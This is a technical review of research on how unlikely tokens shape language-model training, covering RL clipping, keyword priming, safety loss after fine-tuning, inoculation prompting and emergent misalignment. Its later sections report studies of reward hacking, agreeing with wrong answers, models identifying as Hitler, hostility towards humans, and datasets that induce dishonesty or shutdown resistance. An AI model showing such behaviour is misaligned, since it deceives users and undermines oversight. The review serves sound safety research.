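The triggers marked where training became unsafe, but the tokens after them caused the harm. Suppose a trigger has a ratio of 0.0001 and the next token 0.9. The model would now almost never reach the second token, so a full correction would multiply the two ratios and give it a weight of 0.00009. GRPO uses only the token's own ratio, 0.9, which is 10,000 times too large.

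This experiment does not show that very unlikely tokens are harmless in general. GRPO multiplies a trigger's gradient by its tiny ratio, so the triggers contributed almost nothing to the update even before Tian and colleagues removed them. Plain REINFORCE has no such ratio, so the same tokens would have full-sized gradients. The experiment also does not show how much damage the earlier updates did while making the triggers so unlikely.

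Tian and colleagues discarded every penalised answer that contained a trigger, which let them make thousands of updates with only a few rounds of sampling. The method matched or exceeded standard GRPO on four of five models, and training took about two-thirds as long on average.

### The case for restricting unlikely tokens less

Qi and colleagues argue that ratio clipping already restricts unlikely tokens too much. A token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, far above the limit, although less than 1% of the model's probability has moved. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19% of the probability but stays within the limits, because the ratio is 0.81.

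Limits on how much a token's probability can change per batch can make a model slow to learn a new approach. If a rewarded token's probability could rise by only 20% per batch, it would take 47 batches to go from 0.0001 to 0.5. The token would also have to appear in those batches, which is unlikely at first.

One experiment tested the effect of clipping by training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics. Most of the tokens that ordinary clipping removed had probabilities below about 0.15. When the limits were lifted for tokens with probabilities below 0.1, the model learned substantially faster. Both versions were trained on the same data, so the result is direct evidence that clipping unlikely tokens can waste useful training signal.

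The full method ignores the ratio and drops a token only when the absolute change in its probability is too large and the update would increase that change. In larger experiments, it learned faster than GRPO and stayed stable in several settings where other methods collapsed. The method also tightens the limit on likely tokens, which may explain the improved stability.

A less drastic approach keeps the ratio but adjusts its limits. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* sorts tokens into five groups by probability and sets

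distance of the limits from 1 = 0.2 + 3 × standard deviation of the group's ratios

If the ratios in a group have a standard deviation of 0.1, the limits are 0.5 and 1.5. Unlikely tokens usually get the widest limits. In mathematics, the method averaged 39.9 with two updates per batch, compared with 38.7 for DAPO. With 16 updates per batch, the averages were 38.7 for the method and 36.0 for DAPO.

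These results don't directly contradict the finding that unlikely tokens have too much influence. Clipping acts only after a token's probability has changed, while advantage reweighting acts from the first update. A method could reduce the initial weight of unlikely tokens and still let their probabilities change further.

### Rewarding and penalising unlikely tokens

Rewarding an unlikely token affects the model differently from penalising one, and the difference is clearest in the model's entropy. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) classifies a sampled token as unlikely if its probability is below Σp², the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible tokens.

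For a small step that rewards a token, another token gains probability if

p < Σp² − p of the rewarded token

This reverses the rule for negative updates. Rewarding a very unlikely token can therefore also raise the probability of other unlikely tokens, because most of the added probability comes from the most likely token.

The earlier example illustrates this. Its four outputs have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.099 and 0.001, giving an entropy of 0.90. The table shows the entropy after one step of size 1, and what happened when YSS and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on only the corresponding kind of token.

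| Update | Entropy in the example | Result in the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the likeliest output | 0.73 | Stable, but soon stopped improving |
| Penalise the likeliest output | 0.98 | Collapse into random text |
| Reward the least likely output | 1.01 | Collapse into random text |
| Penalise the least likely output | 0.79 | Early improvement, then collapse into repetitive text |

The second and fourth runs used only penalties, so their collapse is unsurprising. The third is stronger evidence that unlikely tokens can cause instability, because it used only tokens from successful answers. But ordinary training mixes all four kinds of update. When YSS and colleagues trained on all the rewarded tokens together, the model performed about as well as with DAPO.

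The clipping experiments of Qi and colleagues fit the same pattern. When they relaxed only the upper limit for unlikely tokens, which allowed larger rewards, entropy stayed high but learning was hardly faster. When they relaxed only the lower limit, which allowed larger penalties, the model learned much faster at first, then lost entropy and got worse. They got the best results when they relaxed both limits.

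*Key Factors* seems to disagree, because it credits penalties with spreading probability and encouraging exploration. It found that the gradient from penalised answers was on average 28° from the full update, while the gradient from rewarded answers was 41° from it. But it did not separate likely penalised tokens from unlikely ones. Penalising likely tokens increases entropy, so both accounts could be right about different tokens.

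The studies also disagree about which unlikely tokens clipping removes. Qi and colleagues found that the removed tokens often came from high-entropy predictions, where the model was choosing among many plausible tokens. *Key Factors* found that they came mostly from low-entropy predictions, where the model strongly favoured a different token. Clipping mainly restricts exploration if the first finding is more typical, but if the second is, it mainly removes tokens that may be mistakes because they conflict with a confident prediction.

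YSS and colleagues drop all the penalties and train only on answers that score above their group's average. This method matched or outperformed GRPO and DAPO on mathematics and question answering, with the largest gains where those methods collapsed. Le Roux and colleagues, however, found that dropping wrong answers reduced accuracy, and they got their best results when correct answers had only 10–20% of the total weight. The findings may differ because Le Roux and colleagues trained their model on a fixed set of answers, while a model that keeps sampling can find new correct answers to learn from.

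## Can training on unlikely outputs change behaviour on unrelated subjects?

Training on an unlikely output can change a model's answers to other questions, but the clearest effects are on related subjects. For example, a text about one colour can change what a model writes about the colour of other things. How far an effect spreads also depends on how similarly the model represents the training text and the new question. Ordinary-looking data can have wide effects too if its examples all push the model in the same direction.

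### How one colour spread to other answers

The most direct evidence comes from *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to write 1,320 short texts, ranging from true facts to shuffled words. Each text contained one of 12 keywords, which were colours, places, jobs or foods. One text claimed that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. A model trained on this text also described sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion.

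Each text had its own training run, in which it replaced one of the eight examples in 20 to 40 consecutive batches. Sun and colleagues then measured how far the keyword had spread, an effect they call priming:

priming score = average of (keyword's probability after training / its probability before)

The average covers prompts on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is", and a few of them can dominate it. If the keyword's probability rises 100-fold on one prompt, from one in a million to one in ten thousand, and doubles on another, from 0.01 to 0.02, the score is 51, although the model would still rarely use the word. Sun and colleagues therefore sampled text from the models as well, and confirmed that higher scores went with more frequent use of the keyword.

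"How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it" studied priming, in which training on a text makes a keyword from it more likely in unrelated contexts. It compared eight measurements taken before training, including the length of the text and the model's loss on it. The keyword's probability in its text had the most consistent correlation with the logarithm of the priming score. Priming was mostly limited to keywords with a probability below about 0.001. This held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and for both fine-tuning and continued pretraining. The pattern appeared after only three presentations of a text, even with 20 batches between them.

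The correlation is not a by-product of dividing by small numbers, because all 110 texts with the same keyword share test prompts, and the keyword's probability on those prompts before training is therefore the same for each text.

Priming mostly stayed within a theme. Training on a text about vermilion had a much weaker effect on questions about countries or jobs, although some effect remained. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that training on unlikely words affects neighbouring subjects, but weaker evidence that it affects unrelated ones.

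### Why unlikely keywords might spread further

The size of a single gradient cannot explain the threshold at a probability of 0.001, because the gradient on the keyword's logit is only about 11% larger there than at 0.1.

The total change needed to learn the text differs much more. If the other logits stay fixed, a keyword that starts at a probability of 0.1 needs its logit to rise by 2.2 to reach 0.5, while one that starts at 0.00001 needs a rise of 11.5. If 30% of that rise carried over to another prompt, the keyword's odds there would increase by a factor of 1.9 in the first case and about 32 in the second.

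Sun and colleagues tested a similar explanation by checking whether priming increased with memorisation of the text during the first five training steps. It did in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma, and they conclude that the mechanism is still unknown. The relationship was also much weaker when they put the text in the prompt instead of training on it, so changes to the parameters seem to matter.

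### Two ways to reduce priming

One remedy is to rewrite the training text so that the keyword is less surprising but the claim stays the same. If the original text describes a ripe banana as vermilion, the rewritten version first describes it as bright red-orange and then adds that "vermilion" is more accurate. Sun and colleagues applied this "stepping-stone" method to the texts that had caused the most priming. It reduced the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma 2B and Llama 7B, and the models still learned the original text. Simple rewording and adding the claim's logical consequences both reduced priming less.

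This experiment is the best evidence that a keyword's low probability causes priming, because it changed that probability directly. But the score counts only the keyword, and some of the effect may have moved to "red-orange".

The other remedy discards the largest parameter changes at the end of training. Removing the top 8% reduced priming by a median of 96% in PaLM 2. The text stayed memorised, and the model's predictions on Wikipedia were no worse. Results were similar in Gemma and Llama. Keeping only the top 15% preserved both memorisation and priming. The largest changes were therefore enough to produce both, but only priming depended heavily on them.

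These changes may not have come from single large gradients. Sun and colleagues trained with Adam, which moves a parameter furthest when its gradients keep the same sign from step to step. The remedy may therefore remove the most consistent part of the update, whether or not one surprising token produced it.

### Safety and a model's own answers

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model comply with more unsafe requests, much as DPO reduced refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiments. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested whether the data's content or the fine-tuning process was responsible. They trained Llama 3.2 1B on questions from two public datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. One version used the datasets' own answers, which they describe as human-written, and the other used answers Llama had generated.

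When given 440 unsafe requests, models trained on Llama's own answers fulfilled far fewer, on average over five runs, than models trained on the original answers. With the Dolly questions, one pass of training on Llama's answers made the model slightly safer, although further passes made it slightly less safe. Individual runs varied considerably. For example, after four passes on the original Dolly answers, models fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the random seed.

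A model's own answers contain few unlikely tokens, so the result fits the idea that training on them weakens safety behaviour. But Fraser and colleagues did not measure token probabilities, and the two sets of answers could also differ in content, style and length.

Training a model on its own answers also changes it little, because their gradients largely cancel on average. The experiment therefore comes close to comparing training with no training. Sorting answers from a single source by token probability would better test the effect of rarity.

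How much safety a model loses in fine-tuning may depend more on what it learns from a token than on how unlikely that token is. In *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a fine-tuned model with its safe original and a deliberately unsafe version. The largest shifts towards the unsafe model came in the first few tokens of a response, which often determine whether it is a refusal. Masking the first five tokens in training improved safety but reduced performance on the task.

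Their own method gives each training token the score

log(probability under the unsafe model / probability under a model trained for the task)

and removes the tokens with the highest scores. A token with a probability of 0.001 under both models scores 0, while one with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05 scores 2.3. The method can therefore keep a very unlikely token and remove a fairly likely one. It preserved both safety and task performance better than methods that remove whole examples.

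### Making an unwanted trait expected

If a trait spreads because it is surprising, making it expected during training should limit the spread. Inoculation prompting does this by adding to the training prompts an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then leaving the instruction out when the model is used. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the method at the same time, and both titled their papers *Inoculation Prompting*.

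Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts had no added instruction, the model adopted both habits when answering unrelated questions. When the prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered in English but still often used capitals. When they included an instruction to use capitals instead, it often answered in Spanish but without the capitals.

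An instruction to answer in Spanish can make a few very unlikely tokens in the training data much more likely. Suppose the first Spanish word has a probability of 0.001 after an ordinary question and 0.9 after the instruction. The magnitude of the gradient on its logit then falls from 0.999 to 0.1. Later Spanish words may be likely with or without the instruction, because they follow the beginning of a Spanish answer.

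Wichers and colleagues tested whether instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training were better at preventing it afterwards. The table shows the correlations.

| Training data | Unwanted behaviour | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | Code that passes only the visible test | Mixtral | 0.57 |
| Mathematics questions | Agreeing with wrong answers | Gemma 2B | 0.57 |
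| Restaurant reviews | Rating reviews higher if they mention ambience | Llama 3 8B | 0.90 |
| Online debates | Harassment | Qwen 2 7B | 0.69 |

A fifth test did not fit the pattern. None of the four instructions made the Qwen 2 base model cheat on programming problems before training, yet all of them reduced the cheating it learned. With two of them, the model wrote more correct solutions than before training, even though every training example was a cheat.

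This exception does not rule out an explanation based on surprise. An instruction could raise the probability of cheating from one in a billion to one in ten thousand without producing any cheating in a test. The log-probability of the training answers under each instruction would be a more sensitive measure.

Tan and colleagues recorded log-probabilities for test answers, not training answers. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on the Spanish answers in capitals, then used a neutral prompt to track the probabilities of ten responses that showed only one of the two traits. When training included the Spanish instruction, capitalised English responses became almost certain, while the probability of Spanish responses without capitals soon stopped rising. This confirms that the model learned to write in capitals but not in Spanish, though it does not show why.

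In another experiment, Tan and colleagues tested the role of expectation more directly. They first trained a model to write in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob", then used these sentences as inoculation prompts. "You are Bob" prevented the spread of Spanish about as well as a direct instruction, although the name had no link to Spanish before the first stage of training. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, so a learned expectation was not always enough.

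A training prompt must describe the trait to stop it from spreading to other subjects. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code, which also made them give harmful answers on other subjects. A prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code prevented most of this, but a similar prompt without that detail did not. Small differences in wording also mattered in experiments by Wichers and colleagues, where "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

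### A smaller change or a conditional one

Tan and colleagues suggest that when a trait is already expected, training has less reason to change the model's general behaviour. Wichers and colleagues express a similar idea as a formula:

change in the trait = k × (level in the training answers − level the instruction already produces)

The change is measured without the instruction, and k is the share of the learning that carries over to that case. Suppose a model normally shows a trait at 10 out of 100, the training answers show it at 90, and k is 1. Ordinary training would raise the model's level to 90. If an instruction already raises the level to 80, training adds only 10, so the model ends at 20 when the instruction is removed.

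In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, k was usually close to 1. The formula also explains why Wichers and colleagues failed to teach a model empathy without playfulness. They asked for playful answers during training, but playful answers also tended to be empathetic, so the instruction blocked both traits.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument using log-likelihoods. If a prompt already raises the log-likelihood of a trait, it "explains away" that part of the training signal, and the model only has to learn the rest. They tested this by planting traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in 5% of the training prompts for Llama 3.1 8B.

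Inoculation and subtracting a score for the trait from the training reward both reduced the planted traits. The second method does not make the training responses any more likely, so reducing surprise is not the only way to limit what a model learns.

Inoculated traits can also return, which a smaller change alone does not explain. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied models whose training had led them to identify as Adolf Hitler. One inoculation prompt asked for answers that a well-known 20th-century person might have given. Models trained with this prompt never identified as Hitler without a system prompt, but did so 90% of the time with the inoculation prompt. The prompt does not mention Hitler, so the models had probably learned the identity and linked it to the prompt.

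The trait can return with other prompts too. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that this happened more often when a new prompt produced hidden states similar to those from the inoculated training prompts. Similar wording was a weaker predictor. The study covered two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models and showed a correlation, so the similarity may not cause the behaviour to return.

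### Is emergent misalignment caused by rarity?

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour caused by training on a narrow task. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start expressing hostility towards humans. An assistant trained to be helpful should rarely write deliberately insecure code, so the low probability of such code is a plausible cause of the broader change.

An experiment on artistic taste gives this idea some support. Tan and colleagues trained models to express unpopular preferences, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on these harmless answers caused some emergent misalignment, while training on popular preferences did not. The unpopular answers were presumably less likely under the original model.

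They also suggested different kinds of character. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts reduced the misalignment, and Tan and colleagues propose that the model had associated the odd tastes with malice. Rarity could explain why the model changed a lot, but not why it became malicious rather than eccentric.

A synthetic experiment in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) provides evidence against rarity as the cause of misalignment spreading to other domains. Models were pretrained on different amounts of a misaligned version of their tasks, then trained on the aligned version, and finally trained for eight steps on one misaligned task. If unfamiliarity caused the spread, more exposure in pretraining should have reduced it. Exposure made little difference for an easy task, but for a hard one it raised the ratio of misalignment in other domains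 to misalignment on the trained task from about 0.20 to 0.37.

Pretraining exposure is only a rough guide to token probability, though, because the later aligned training may have made the misaligned answers unlikely in every model.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) looked at which questions are affected. They took 822 questions from a public chatbot site and computed each one's distance from the training prompts in the original model's hidden states:

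distance = 1 − cosine similarity to the average training prompt

The model was then fine-tuned, and GPT-5.4 scored how harmful its answers were. Questions closer to the training prompts tended to get more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single question. Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the noise, and chose the layer with the best correlation for each model. Open-ended questions were also closer to three of the four training sets, which could explain part of the result. The exception was the insecure code set, and distance still predicted the harm there.

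Changing the format of the training data suggests that similarity matters. Li and colleagues rewrote some conversational answers as computer code, so that the odd preference for recorder solos became the return value of a function about musical taste. They also turned insecure code into advice. These changes kept the content the same but reduced the misalignment rate by an average of 52.5%. Putting an odd preference inside a function does not obviously make it more likely, so rarity does not naturally explain the drop.

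Rarity and distance can both matter. Sun and colleagues compared training texts and found that less likely keywords spread further, while Li and colleagues compared test questions and found stronger effects on those closer to the training data. Ren's decomposition includes both factors, since it multiplies the gap between prediction and target by the similarity between the training and test inputs. Li and colleagues leave perplexity to future work, so their results do not show how much accounting for rarity would improve predictions of these effects.

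### Large updates and shared directions

How much an update changes an unrelated answer depends on the dot product of two gradients, as with the G-effect in unlearning. Because the dot product depends on the angle between the gradients as well as their sizes, a large update does not necessarily change the answer.

Many small updates can change the answer to an unrelated question more than one large update does, if their gradients align better with that answer's gradient. Suppose one very unlikely output has a gradient of size 10 and a cosine of 0.01 with the gradient of the unrelated answer. Its effect on that answer is proportional to 10 × 0.01, or 0.1. If 100 likelier outputs each have a gradient of size 0.2 and a cosine of 0.3, their combined effect is proportional to 100 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 6, which is 60 times as large.

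Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a common direction of change by comparing models' internal activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. The changes on training prompts were moderately to highly similar to those on unrelated test questions. This shows that the effects of narrow training can spread in a common direction, but not that unlikely tokens determine that direction.

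The direction associated with harmful answers varies between datasets. Li and colleagues extracted it from models trained on different data. A cosine similarity of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Model | Training sets compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
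| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

Datasets in a conversational format led to similar activation directions, even when their subjects differed. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.28%. A correction based on one kind of training can therefore make a model trained on another kind more misaligned.

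### Ordinary-looking data with unexpected effects

Training data can have side effects even if nothing in it looks unusual. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) cite business-skill training data that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. They searched automatically for similar cases and found 6,575 small datasets that increased one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. Language models judged many of these datasets to be as natural as real fine-tuning data.

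In this study, "surprising" means that a reader would not expect the side effect, not that the training answers have low probability. In 63% of trials, machine-learning researchers who read the datasets correctly named a behaviour that the data caused, compared with 86% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 50% for random guessing. Naming the specific behaviour for which the data had been selected was harder. The researchers were correct 21% of the time and the model 57%, compared with 12.5% by chance.

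The side effects often carried over to other models. The search used Qwen3 1.7B, but 72% of the datasets also increased the behaviour in all five other models tested, including one eight times as large. The effects therefore depend heavily on the data, not just on one model's peculiarities. Of the datasets whose effects were hardest to predict, only 53% increased the behaviour in all five.

One of the search methods rewrites ordinary answers and rewards each new answer according to how much one training step on it would raise the log-probability of the target behaviour relative to neutral behaviour. This directly favours answers whose updates share a direction with updates towards the target behaviour. A larger gradient can increase the reward only if it points in that direction.

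The side effects were often modest, and some disappeared when Ye and colleagues repeated the training. They also measured naturalness using language model ratings, so a dataset rated as natural could still contain some very unlikely tokens. Sorting the datasets by token probability would show whether those with the least likely answers also have the largest side effects.
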